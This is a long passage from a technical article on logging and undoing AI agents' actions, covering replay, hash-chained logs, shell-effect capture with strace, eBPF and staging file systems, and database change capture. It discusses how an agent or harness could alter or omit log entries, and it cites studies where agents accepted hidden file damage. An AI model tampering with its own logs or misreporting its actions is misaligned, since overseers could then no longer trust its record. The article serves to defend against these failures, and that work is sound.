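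How ActiveGraph replays a run depends on the mode. Permissive replay, the default for loading an old run, takes events from the log and uses recorded responses wherever the requests match. If someone has edited a prompt, the request no longer matches and ActiveGraph makes a fresh call. Incident investigators should therefore disconnect the replay from live services first, or it could change more data. Strict replay runs the code again, compares each new event with the recorded one and reports the first difference. It fails on code that reads the clock, which permissive replay accepts.

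ActiveGraph includes a demonstration in which an agent researches three companies and writes a memo on each. The run makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and produces 671 events. Each claim in a memo links to its supporting evidence and to the model request that produced it. Nakajima repeated the run and got the same counts, but even the first run used prerecorded responses and called no outside service. The demonstration is good evidence that the bookkeeping works, but it doesn't test recovery from changes to live data.

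Replay also takes longer as the log grows. ActiveGraph has no way to shorten it and replays even a million events in full. Fowler's solution is to save the state each night and replay only later events. The agent system in *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) rebuilds its working memory at startup from at most the last 30 days of records, unless its operator changes the setting.

### What replay cannot rebuild

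The main objection to event sourcing for agents is that replay restores the agent's state but doesn't undo its changes to outside systems. The shop could recover every message and tool result from run 41 and still have the wrong rule in its pricing file and the wrong prices in its database. Nakajima concedes that a tool with outside effects still has them when it first runs, and that only the record of them can be replayed. Running the agent's commands again wouldn't rebuild the database either, because other people and programs change the same systems, as Balakrishnan and colleagues note.

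The solution is to record each effect as an event that includes the old value, as e3 and e5 do in the shop's log. A program can fold over these events to compute what the agent left in each row, and can reverse a change by restoring the old value from its event.

Before a file tool writes, L3M's harness saves the file's old bytes in Git's storage, and at the end of each turn it groups the saved files into one commit. Rewinding to an earlier turn restores every file that these tools have changed since. The rewind becomes a new entry in the log, so the undone steps remain on record. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved that a restored file has exactly the bytes it had before, provided that Git returns what it stored. The saved bytes last only until Git clears out old data, and a rewind cannot recall anything that has left the machine,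 such as a web request.

The reply works only if the system records the effects of the agent's actions. For a shell command, a log of tool calls has no equivalent of e5 unless another tool records what the command changes. The log also misses changes made by other people. If an employee has since raised row 5310 to $18.50, a fold over the agent's events still gives $17.96. The shop can use the log to see what the agent did, but it must read the current price from the database before writing anything back.

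### ESAA and the missing file writes

dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, goes further in controlling who makes changes. In this system the agent cannot write to the project at all. It submits a proposal that names a file and includes a patch, meaning the text of the change. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, checks the proposal against a set of rules, writes the file and adds events to the log. This is a promising arrangement for reversal, because every write goes through one program that could easily save the old content first.

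ESAA's full design has 15 event types, including one that contains the agent's proposed patch and another that records that the orchestrator wrote a file. In the second of two case studies, four agents worked on a clinical dashboard, and the log used only five event types. These types recorded the version of the task list, a task becoming ready, an agent claiming a task, the agent completing it, and the end of a phase. dos Santos Filho argues that readers can infer the file writes from the sequence of claims and completions.

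That inference may be good enough for tracking progress, but not for reversing changes. A typical line from this log contains a time, an action, a task number, the agent's name and a result such as "Rules documented". It has no file path, patch or earlier content, so a reader can guess that the agent wrote something, but not what it replaced. The 15-type version would be better, since someone can reverse a patch that lists the lines it removed. However, ESAA's format requires only that the patch is not empty, so the patch might not list those lines. A team that kept the project in Git could recover the old files from there, but not from the event log.

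The reduction also saved very little. All 86 events in the second case study took up about 15 kilobytes.

ESAA's verification step replays the events, computes a hash of the resulting task list and compares it with a stored hash. The hash covers the tasks and the list of files attached to each, but not the files' contents, so the check would still return "ok" if somebody changed every line of source code.

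Dos Santos Filho states that ESAA records an event before any irreversible effect, but in his list of orchestrator steps, the file write comes before the log append. A crash between those steps would leave a changed file with no event recording the change.

### Detecting changes to the log

An agent that has gone wrong may alter its own log, and so may a person who wants to hide a mistake. A hash chain makes many such alterations detectable. Each event gets a hash computed from the event itself and the hash before it:

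*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*))

*H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Shaw's service writes each event in a standard form of JSON before hashing it, so the same event always produces the same bytes and therefore the same hash.

If someone changes the row count in e5 from 1,200 to 200, the stored *h*(5) no longer matches the event. If they recompute *h*(5), *h*(6) no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering events in the middle also breaks the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, the verification step reports the first break and whether it comes from a missing number, a wrong link or altered content.

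The chain protects only what goes into the hash. Event e5 holds a reference to the price log, so without the `values_hash` field someone could rewrite the old prices and leave the chain intact. Hashing a fingerprint of the values instead of the values themselves also lets *aiAuthZ* erase sensitive content without breaking the chain.

Verifying a chain does not detect entries missing from the end. If someone deletes e7 and e8, the remaining six events still verify, and the upload disappears from the record. A crash can also remove the last entries. Shaw set a database to confirm each save before the data had reached the disk, then killed it. Over five runs, the crashes lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per run, and all the chains still verified. Five similar runs with the database's default setting, which waits for the disk, lost nothing.

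The solution is to keep the latest hash and its event number somewhere else. *aiAuthZ* suggests cloud storage that prevents overwriting and deletion. If that storage contains *h*(8), the check will fail for a log that stops at e6, and also for one in which an intruder has altered an event and recomputed all the later hashes. Events written since the last outside copy can still be changed or removed undetected, so the copies should be frequent. Shaw's service periodically sealed its records with signed checkpoints, and at times several hundred events were not yet sealed. For the shop, the end of each agent run would be a good time to make a copy.

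### False entries and the right to write

A hash chain cannot expose an entry that was false when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made its harness write false records. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28. If the shop's harness had originally written "200 rows" in e5, the chain would have preserved that false number.

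*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains why better signatures and hashes can't reveal omitted actions. If two histories differ only in one action, and the agent's side leaves that action out of its log, both histories produce the same log with the same signatures and hashes. No test of the log alone can tell them apart. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees the integrity of the events it receives but lists completeness as a non-goal.

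Detecting a false or missing log entry requires a separate record written by another system, such as the database's own log of changes. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between the harness and the model separately and compared it with the harness's log. In one set of tests, they detected 64 of 66 alterations this way, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

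The agent should have no write access to the log. This is easy to get wrong because a shell command usually runs under an account on the same machine, and if that account can write to the log file, one command can empty it. In L3M, only the harness writes the log, which never appears among the files the agent can edit. LogAct lets each component append only certain types of entry and runs the Executor separately from the components that approve actions. A compromised Executor can still report false results, but it cannot forge an approval.

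The shop has one remaining weakness of this kind, which is that a faulty script could add false entries to the price log. The script changes prices through the account `shop_batch` and writes the old values to the log in the same transaction, so the account needs permission to add entries. The shop can fix this by having the database write the entries through a trigger, a routine that runs automatically whenever a row changes. If the trigger runs under a different account, `shop_batch` needs no access to the price log.

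## Recording what shell commands really change

A database trigger records price changes no matter which program sends them, but ordinary file systems have nothing similar. Suppose `reprice.sh` also writes the new price list to `pricelist.csv`, moves the previous list to an archive folder and deletes a temporary file. The shop's log of tool calls would not show any of these file changes.

### Why the command text is not enough

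Like `./reprice.sh`, many commands take their instructions from files, so the same text can have different effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and recompile a project. `make` takes its instructions from a file in the project. The command deletes only the `build` folder in one of the paper's two projects, but deletes the source code and the Git history in the other.

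Installing a package can start programs that don't appear in the command. `npm install` downloads the JavaScript packages that a project depends on, and a package can include install scripts that run any program. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that earlier versions automatically ran these scripts and compiled some packages. Version 12, announced in July in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), runs a dependency's scripts only if the project allows them. According to npm's documentation, the project lists the allowed packages in its `package.json` file, and each installation ends with a list of the packages whose scripts npm skipped.

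The effects of `npm install` depend on the version of npm, the project's list of packages allowed to run install scripts, and the contents of those packages. Recording the npm version and a hash of `package.json` can help explain an installation later, but it doesn't show which files an allowed script changed.

The command in the log may also differ from the one that ran. A command passes through several programs between the model and the shell, and each can misread its quotation marks or backslashes. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed commands recorded in working sessions on Windows through the same steps, ending in a program that only reported what it received. Claude Code's Bash tool had altered 902 of the 7,491 commands (12.0%) that contained long text, multi-line blocks or paired backslashes. Of the 663 commands with altered backslashes,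 535 had run the wrong action without any reported error. On Linux, harnesses that passed the command to the shell as a single argument altered none. A log should therefore include both the model's text and the program name and arguments that the operating system received.

### Predicting effects and comparing files

The capture method with the least overhead is to read the command, and perhaps the scripts it names, and work out what it will do. The overhead is almost zero, but this method doesn't save the old contents of files and misses anything inside a compiled program.

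Wu and colleagues tested how useful such predictions are to a model that approves or blocks commands. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The model blocked commands in 61.8% of the safe twins when it worked from predicted effects, compared with 1.0% when it saw the effects of an actual run. Because it blocked so much, slightly fewer of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with predictions (3.9%) than with actual effects (7.8%). That caution may be acceptable when approving commands, but a log based on predictions would record many changes that never happened.

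Another method is to compare the files before and after the command. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a shell tool whose description tells the model that the harness doesn't track which files a command touched, and suggests running `git status` or `git diff` afterwards. That is a reasonable first check, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that Git misses everything outside the project and any file the user has told it to ignore. Ignored files often include secrets and large data files. The agent can also delete the Git history, because it is stored in an ordinary folder.

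For a fuller comparison, the program lists every file in the chosen folders with its size, permissions and hash, both before and after running the command. Hashing reads every byte, so it takes longer when there is more data. A hash can prove that a file changed but can't restore it, so the program must also copy the files beforehand if the shop wants their old contents. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of coding agents, stores the differences beside each command and its output.

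Comparing files before and after a command misses any that the command created and then deleted, and it captures only the last version of a file that changed several times. It also doesn't show who made a change. If an employee edits a file while the command is running, the edit looks like the agent's work.

### Notifications and system-call traces

File-change notifications show some of what happens between two listings. On Linux, a program can use an interface called inotify to receive a notification from the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a file in a given folder is created, changed, moved or deleted. This adds little overhead because the kernel reports only on watched folders. A notification contains a name and a type of event but no file contents, and it arrives after the change, too late to copy the old version.

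Inotify doesn't identify which process caused an event, although a related interface, fanotify, does. Inotify also doesn't watch subfolders automatically, so a command can create a folder and fill it before the recorder starts watching it. If events arrive faster than the recorder reads them, the kernel discards some and sends an overflow notice. The recorder should write that notice to the action log to show where the record has a gap.

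System-call tracing records the requests that a program must make to the kernel to open, rename or delete a file. The Linux tool `strace` stops the program at every system call and prints the call with its result. It can also follow any programs that the command starts, so a trace of `reprice.sh` would show the script opening the pricing file and writing `pricelist.csv`. The trace would not contain the old price list, and it can miss changes that a program makes through a memory-mapped file.

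*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) rates this kind of tracing as inefficient because the computer must keep switching between the program, the kernel and the tracer. But it needs no access to the host machine, so it works in some restricted environments where nothing else does.

The output is also bulky. Caper, an approval system built by Wu and colleagues, runs each command under `strace` in an isolated copy of the workspace. The median trace was 62.5 kilobytes, most of it routine activity such as loading software libraries. Caper reduces this to a median of 0.9 kilobytes by keeping only file changes, connection attempts, printed output and reads of sensitive files. In one case, a script that was supposed to check dependencies read a credentials file and tried to connect to outside servers. Caper reduced that trace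 from 165 kilobytes to a 3.4-kilobyte report.

Caper still compares the workspace before and after the command to find lasting changes, and it shows the changed lines of small text files. In one task, the report showed that a deployment tool had replaced the contents of a source file with a single comment. When Wu and colleagues left such details out of the reports, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%.

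Caper's sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. An incident record should keep the full trace as well as the short report, because the report leaves out most events and summarizes others once it exceeds its size limit.

### Kernel probes

eBPF is a faster way to watch system activity. This Linux feature lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks each one for safety and then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a file being opened. Recent tools including *Agent-Warden* (2026) and AgentSight use eBPF to monitor AI agents.

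Houssel and colleagues compared eBPF with four other methods: system-call tracing from outside the kernel, periodic file-system snapshots, Linux's built-in audit system (auditd) and separately built kernel modules. They judged the methods on portability, efficiency, coverage, safety and resistance to tampering. Auditd handles a sustained stream of events poorly. Kernel modules have to be adapted to each kernel version and can crash the machine if they are faulty. Only eBPF fully met their standards for efficiency, coverage and safety.

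They then measured how much extra processor time different kinds of eBPF program used. The tests opened 50,000 network connections, wrote 50,000 files of 512 kilobytes each, or started a small program 50,000 times. A probe that records only the start of an operation can log changes that the kernel then refused, so the table also gives the cost of recording the result. All three probes here ran at the kernel's security checks:

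| Probe | Network: start / with result | Files: start / with result | Processes: start / with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General function probe (kprobe) | 1.10% / 1.40% | 8.99% / 12.99% | 1.10% / 2.10% |
| Faster function probe (tracing) | 0.82% / 1.22% | 7.01% / 10.01% | 1.04% / 2.04% |
| Security probe (LSM) | 0.89% / 0.89% | 7.27% / 7.27% | 1.13% / 1.13% |

The security probe adds the same overhead either way because it runs last, after every other check has allowed the operation. It also reads the details of a request after the kernel has copied them, which makes the record more trustworthy. Probes on system calls add overhead of 0.76% to 1.66% for network activity, 8.12% to 9.10% for files and 1.15% to 1.30% for processes, even without recording results.

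Running the agent's commands in their own container, an isolated environment on the same machine, reduces the overhead further. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and recorded only one. In the process test, attaching the security probe directly to that container added 0.45% overhead, checking every event inside the probe added 0.85%, and recording everything and filtering it later added 1.66%. The container also keeps the agent's events separate from those of staff.

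Low overhead is of little use if the recorder loses events. Houssel and colleagues tested complete recording tools with events whose true number they knew, and calculated the loss as

loss = (1 − recorded events / expected events) × 100%.

The eAudit tool monitored 81 system calls and lost no events, while using 5.9% more processor time in the network test and 12% more in the file test. Four tools that also built a provenance graph, which links data to the activities that used or produced it, lost 90% to 100% of events in most tests. CamFlow, one of the four, lost none in the process test but about 95% in the other two. These workloads were deliberately heavy, and the tools would probably lose far fewer events from a short script. Still, it seems wise to save the raw events first and build any graph from them later.

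Probes usually record what happened to a file without saving its contents. The shop would learn that `reprice.sh` replaced `pricelist.csv`, and when, but would still need a copy of the old list to undo the change.

### YoloFS: holding changes until a person accepts them

A file-system layer can keep a file's old contents because every change passes through the layer before reaching the real file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a layer of this kind that covers the whole file system of a Linux machine. Agents such as Claude Code run each command inside it and see their changes as if they were real, but the original files stay untouched until the user commits the changes.

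YoloFS uses three structures for this work, which is called staging. A store holds the contents of new and changed files under numbers instead of names. A map in memory links each path to a numbered file in the store, to a location among the original files, or to nothing if the agent has deleted it. A journal on disk records every change to the map.

The journal has three types of record for changes. A stage record (S) links a path to a numbered file, a delete record (D) marks a path as absent, and a rename record (R) moves an item to another path. Each record also includes what the path pointed to before the change. A rename record includes this for both the old and new paths, since the move may have replaced something at the new path.

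The paper illustrates the journal with six system calls in a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`:

| Call | Journal record | Previous location in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | S: `a/x` leads to staged file 1 | Original file `a/x` |
| 2. Write to `a/x` | None | None |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | D: `a/y` | Original file `a/y` |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | R: `a/x` to `a/y` | Staged file 1 at `a/x`; nothing at `a/y` |
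| 5. Create folder `c` | S: `c` leads to staged folder 2 | Nothing |
| 6. Rename folder `a` to `c/b` | R: `a` to `c/b` | Original folder `a`; nothing at `c/b` |

The agent now sees a folder `c/b` with two files, `y` and `z`. Comparing listings would show that three files had vanished and two had appeared. The journal shows that the current `y` was originally `x`, that the agent deleted the original `y`, and that `z` only moved with its folder. All three original files are still in place underneath.

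The second call leaves no record because the path already points to staged file 1, and YoloFS writes directly to that file. If a command writes to the same staged file several times, YoloFS keeps only the last version.

YoloFS does keep versions between commands. After each command, it adds a snapshot marker to the journal, and the next command that opens a staged file for writing gets a fresh copy. The previous-location fields let YoloFS list what one command changed by reading only the records between two markers. To undo a command, the agent returns to an earlier marker. YoloFS recomputes the map from the journal and adds a record of the return. It never deletes the abandoned steps, so the agent can go back to them if the undo was a mistake, and an investigator can still read them.

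Only the user can commit. When they do, YoloFS replaces, moves or deletes the original files and no longer protects their old contents. If the shop might discover a mistake the next day, it should use the journal before committing to find and copy every original file that will be overwritten or deleted.

Staging can add little delay. In tests on a 1-gigabyte file, YoloFS read and wrote within 2% of the speed of the ordinary Linux file system beneath it. OverlayFS, the staging layer built into Linux, was up to 23% slower. OverlayFS also copies a whole file to rename it, and in the tests it could not create more than about 50 snapshots. After a session of work on the Linux kernel's source code, YoloFS needed 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

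### Does showing agents their changes help?

The YoloFS tests included 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code checker deleted source files. After every command, Claude Code saw a list of the changed files, but nothing prompted it to look for damage. In 8 tasks, it noticed the problem and returned to the earlier snapshot. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, it considered it normal for a deployment script to copy the source folder and then delete the original. The changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other.

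YoloFS's protection did not hinder Claude Code on 112 routine file tasks. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it.

The damage tests used projects with at most 41 lines of code, and later results were less encouraging. Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks with a different model. The agent undid changes in 66 tasks, and 35.3% of the 102 ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no protection and 7.8% with Caper. Caper asks a separate model to judge the changes before keeping them, whereas in this test the agent that ran the command decided. An agent's failure to object is therefore weak evidence that a change was correct, and the shop should keep the old files either way.

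### Flowsh: adding what the command read

YoloFS asks the user about certain sensitive reads and records the answers, but it doesn't log every file that a command reads. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that does. Flowsh uses eBPF to record each file a command opens for reading and OverlayFS to stage the files it changes. A separate program checks network requests before they leave the machine.

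Flowsh is meant to stop untrusted or confidential data from reaching the wrong place. If a command has read an untrusted web page and then tries to change a protected file, Flowsh prompts the user first. The same record would help the shop trace its mistake by showing that `reprice.sh` read the pricing file before it wrote the price list. The link between the two files is only approximate, because Flowsh treats opening a file as reading all of it, and treats everything a command read as something that may have influenced everything it wrote.

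To avoid losing events, Kim and colleagues also have Flowsh pause the command when the buffer that holds the eBPF records is 75% full, until it has emptied the buffer to 25%. If Flowsh still misses a record, it treats the command as if it could have read any file. This may cause an unnecessary approval request, but it prevents a missing record from being taken as proof that nothing happened.

Flowsh is slower than YoloFS and less useful for undoing changes. With Flowsh, a simple command took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in a permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. The user must accept or reject all of a command's file changes together, and once Flowsh has applied them, it keeps no series of earlier versions to return to. A team could get most of both designs' benefits by staging files as YoloFS does and recording reads with a probe limited to the agent's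 container.

### Gaps that remain

Even a careful combination of these methods leaves some ordinary gaps:

| Gap | Example in the shop | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A background service does the work | The database server changes the 1,200 rows, so a trace of the script shows only messages to the server | Use the service's own record |
| A process outlives the command | The script starts a program that rewrites the price list five minutes later | Keep recording until every process in the container has ended |
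| The recorder drops events | An installation creates files faster than the recorder can save the events | Log every overflow, then compare the files in full |
| The effect is on another machine | The agent uploads the price list to cloud storage | Use the remote service's record |

Flowsh covers the second gap by ending every process when its command finishes, but this also breaks legitimate work. In one set of tests, 21 of its 86 failed runs needed a server or another program to keep running.

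Caper turns off network access during trial runs and reports attempted connections, because undoing file changes can't take back data already sent from the machine. This would also stop `reprice.sh` from reaching a database on another server, so the shop would need a test copy of the database to try the script this way.

### Testing whether the log is complete

The shop can measure its file log by running a script whose effects it already knows:

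1. Copy the workspace to a disposable machine and switch on the same logging that the agent normally has.
2. Record the path, permissions and SHA-256 hash of every file the script could reach, including files that Git ignores.
3. Have the agent run a script that creates, overwrites, deletes and renames a known list of files. Include a file that changes twice and one that a background process changes after the script ends.
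4. Wait for every process to finish, then record all the paths and hashes again.
5. Compare the changed paths with those in the log.

If *C* is the set of paths that changed and *L* is the set of paths in the log, the share that the log caught is

coverage = |*C* ∩ *L*| / |*C*|.

In an invented test, the hashes show 40 changed paths. Each rename counts as two, because one path disappears and another appears.

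| Known effect | Changed paths | Caught by the log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Overwritten | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Deleted | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Renamed | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 85% |

The total matters less than the reasons for the six misses. Suppose the two creations the log missed were in a folder that the recorder didn't monitor, and a background process made the four missed overwrites after the log entry had closed. The log would then miss every change in that folder and every change a background process makes after an entry closes. The shop should fix both faults and repeat the test.

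Logging a changed path doesn't guarantee that the shop can restore the file. The script overwrote 12 files and deleted 8, and the log recorded changes to 16 of these 20 files. The tester checks each saved copy by comparing its hash with the file's hash from before the run. Suppose one copy fails because the file changed twice and the recorder saved only the version between the two changes. The shop could then restore 15 of the 20 files, or 75%, although the log recorded 85% of the changed paths.

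The tester should also look for paths that are in the log but not among the changed files. Some will be temporary files that the script created and deleted, which belong in the log. Others may be false entries, such as a deletion that the kernel refused.

A small test won't show whether a recorder drops events under heavy load, so the tester can repeat the test with a script that creates 50,000 small files. If the log contains only 48,500 of them, the loss is 3% by Houssel and colleagues' formula, and a cleanup based on the log would miss 1,500 files.

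Restoration is also worth testing with linked files and with subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints skip linked files when restoring and usually omit edits by subagents.

Even with a perfect score, we would learn nothing about the product prices. If the database server keeps its data on the tested machine, the hashes will show that some large files changed, but not which 1,200 rows changed or what they held before.

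## Recording database changes row by row

A database server already records every row change in a transaction log so that it can recover from a crash. Change data capture (CDC) reads the committed changes from this log and turns them into a stream of events, usually one per row. A CDC stream can cover every table the agent might reach, whereas the shop's price log covers one column of one table. But some of the most common default settings leave out the old values, so an event can show that a price changed but not what it was before.

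### From a commit to a row event

In PostgreSQL, the price cut reaches the stream in four steps:

1. As the script's SQL statement changes each row, the server appends a record of the change to its write-ahead log.
2. The script commits, and the server appends a commit record. If the script had rolled back instead, none of its changes would appear in the stream.
3. A decoder in the server collects the transaction's records and uses the table's definition to translate them into column names and values.
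4. A program outside the server, such as the open-source tool Debezium, receives 1,200 row events, saves them and confirms how far it has read.

The server keeps its log until the reader confirms receipt. AWS's *Avoiding performance issues with REPLICA IDENTITY FULL in RDS for PostgreSQL* warns that if a reader falls far behind, the retained log can fill the disk, which stops the database from accepting writes. A CDC setup therefore needs an alarm for a slow or stopped reader.

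MySQL, another database system, has a separate log for this purpose, called the binary log. According to Readyset's *Replication Internals*, each transaction in it starts with an identifier, followed by a description of the table and then the row events. An insert event contains an after-image, a delete event contains a before-image, and an update event contains both.

CDC must be running before the incident. PostgreSQL omits the details a decoder needs from its log unless logical decoding, its mechanism for CDC, is switched on. Version 19 lets administrators switch it on without restarting the server (PostgreSQL, 2026). However, *The wal_level you set is not the wal_level you get* points out that this cannot add the missing details to log records written earlier.

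### Writing the SQL that reverses an event

With old values switched on, the event for one wrongly discounted product might look like this:

```json
{
  "op": "u",
  "table": "products",
  "txId": "T9",
  "committed": "14:02:07",
  "before": {"id": 5310, "tag": "clear glass", "price": "19.95"},
  "after":  {"id": 5310, "tag": "clear glass", "price": "17.96"}
}
```

The code `u` stands for update. Only the price differs between the two images, so the reversal sets the old price and uses the key and the new price to find the row:

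`UPDATE products SET price = 19.95 WHERE id = 5310 AND price = 17.96;`

The last condition leaves the row alone if its price has changed since.

To reverse an insert, the shop deletes the new row, and to reverse a delete, it inserts the old one. Suppose the script had also added one promotion and deleted another:

| Event | Before | After | SQL that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | null | id 88, "Clearance", 10% | `DELETE FROM promotions WHERE id = 88 AND name = 'Clearance' AND percent = 10;` |
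| Delete | id 61, "Spring sale", 15% | null | `INSERT INTO promotions (id, name, percent) VALUES (61, 'Spring sale', 15);` |

Reversals must run in the opposite order to the original changes. In an example from the MySQL manual, one transaction inserts a row named "apple", renames it "pear" and gives it a date, and then deletes it. To reverse it, a program would insert the "pear" row, change it back to "apple" with no date, and delete it. The opposite order also helps with linked tables. If a script deleted a purchase's line items and then the purchase itself, the reversal restores the purchase first, so that the line items have a purchase record to refer to.

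MySQL's log reader, `mysqlbinlog`, can print row events in a form close to SQL, but copying its output can cause errors. It shows the empty date of the "apple" row as `@3=NULL`. In a `WHERE` clause, `= NULL` never matches anything, so the reversal must use `IS NULL`. The output also replaces column names with numbers, so `@3` means the third column, which may be a different one if someone has since rearranged the table. Changing `binlog_row_metadata` from `MINIMAL` to `FULL` adds the column names to the log for other programs to use.

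### Settings that keep or discard old values

Each PostgreSQL table has a setting, called replica identity, that determines which old values go into the log. The setting was originally meant to help a copy of the database find the row that changed. A primary key is usually enough for that, so by default PostgreSQL records only the old values of the primary key columns. Debezium's *Clarify presence of old values when not using REPLICA IDENTITY FULL* adds that even those are missing when an update changes only other columns. With the default setting, the shop would receive 1,200 events without any old prices.

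This command makes PostgreSQL record the old values of every column from then on:

`ALTER TABLE products REPLICA IDENTITY FULL;`

AWS estimates that this roughly doubles the size of the log record for each update, and the increase can be much larger for tables with long values stored separately from the row. AWS advises against the setting for busy tables with large columns. Its other main concern is that a copy of the database may be slow to find each changed row, but a program that only saves events doesn't need to find those rows. The shop's product table changes a few times a day, so the setting would add little overhead.

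Adding a table to a CDC stream can also make ordinary updates and deletes fail. According to PostgreSQL's *Publication*, the database rejects these operations with an error if the stream includes them and the table has no usable replica identity. This usually happens because the table has no primary key.

MySQL's default settings are better suited to this. The binary log is on, it logs changes row by row, and `binlog_row_image` is set to `full`, so the before-image and after-image both contain every column. With `minimal`, the before-image contains only the columns needed to identify the row, and the after-image contains only the columns that received a value. A session with sufficient privileges can change this setting for itself, so the agent's account should not have those privileges. By default, MySQL can delete log files after 30 days, so the shop must copy the events elsewhere to keep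 them longer.

Aurora DSQL, Amazon's PostgreSQL-compatible cloud database, uses a different format. According to AWS's *Understanding CDC records*, an update record contains the whole row after the change, but its `before` field is null. A delete record contains only the primary key.

For a table with a primary key, the old values available are:

| System and setting | After a price update | After a deletion |
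|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, `DEFAULT` | None | Primary key |
| PostgreSQL, `FULL` | All columns | All columns |
| MySQL, `full` | All columns | All columns |
| MySQL, `noblob` | All except long text and binary columns | All except long text and binary columns |
| MySQL, `minimal` | Primary key | Primary key |
| Aurora DSQL | None | Primary key |

### Using an earlier after-image as the old value

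If an event has no before-image, the previous event for the same row may supply one. The row's state just before change *n* is its state just after change *n* − 1:

before(*n*) = after(*n* − 1)

Suppose the shop used Aurora DSQL and had these records for row 5310:

| Record | When | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole table | Nine weeks before the run | 21.00 |
| Update event | Three weeks before the run | 19.95 |
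| The agent's update event | During the run | 17.96 |

The event before the agent's change gives the correct old price of $19.95. The same method works for a deleted row, because its last after-image contains every column needed to reinsert the row.

This method fails without warning if a record is missing. If the shop had lost the event from three weeks before the run, the search would find $21.00 in the table copy, a plausible but wrong price.

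The table copy is essential because a product whose price has not changed since the stream began has no earlier event. The shop should start the stream before copying the table, so that no change is missed between the two. Some changes will be in both, but this is harmless because each after-image contains the whole row.

AWS's *Change data capture streams* warns that Aurora DSQL can deliver records for the same row out of order and more than once. The receiving program must remove duplicates, which share a key and commit time, then sort the remaining records by commit time. If the table has no primary key, the program cannot do this reliably or match a deletion to the deleted row.

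Other systems may need a separate search for each column. With MySQL's `minimal` setting, the previous event might contain only a new stock level, and the last recorded price could be several events earlier. PostgreSQL's default setting similarly omits long values that an update leaves unchanged.

### What row events miss

The most dangerous gap is `TRUNCATE`, a command that empties a table in one step. PostgreSQL records it in the stream as a separate operation, without the rows it removed, and a stream can be set to leave it out. The shop can deny the agent's account permission to use `TRUNCATE`, so the agent has to use `DELETE`, which produces an event for every row.

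Changes to a table's structure can also destroy data without producing row events. If an agent drops the `tag` column, or changes its type so that long tags no longer fit, PostgreSQL's stream doesn't include the old tags. The binary log contains the statements that create or alter tables, but a statement that drops a column doesn't contain the column's values. In Aurora DSQL, records stop including the column. Earlier after-images may still have its values, and a copy of the table made before the change does.

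A statement that changes one table can also change others. Deleting a product may also delete its reviews through a cascade, a rule that removes rows when the row they depend on is deleted. PostgreSQL records these deletions as ordinary row events in the same transaction. MySQL long carried out cascades inside its storage engine without logging them, so the shop should test its version by deleting a product that has reviews.

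Triggers can complicate the reversal. If a trigger adds a line to a price history whenever a price changes, reversing 970 prices will add 970 more lines. If the shop also removes the lines the trigger added when the prices were first changed, the history will show the repair but not the mistake. The shop should decide in advance whether to reverse the rows that triggers wrote.

Aurora DSQL also combines all of a transaction's changes to a row into one record. If the script cut a price twice in one transaction, from $19.95 to $17.96 and then to $16.16, the stream would contain only $16.16. A row created and deleted in the same transaction leaves no record, so MySQL's "apple" example would not appear. The shop can still reverse the changes, because it only needs to undo their net effect, but the missing steps can hide how the mistake happened. AWS recommends running each statement in its own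 transaction if an audit must include every statement. That would be a bad choice for the shop, because a crash could then leave a job half finished.

### What databases recovered in the LibreDB study

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested how much damage databases can undo. They develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool. For the test, they created live and test data for an invented shop and marked every 50th row of the live data. They counted a loss as permanent if a marked row was still missing or wrongly altered after the database's own recovery features had run.

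One part of the study involved no AI model. A script made up to 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row, in four databases. The table shows how many of the mistakes that applied to each database caused permanent loss with unrestricted access:

| Preparation | PostgreSQL | MySQL | MariaDB | SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 15 of 17 |
| Minimum backup | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 17 |

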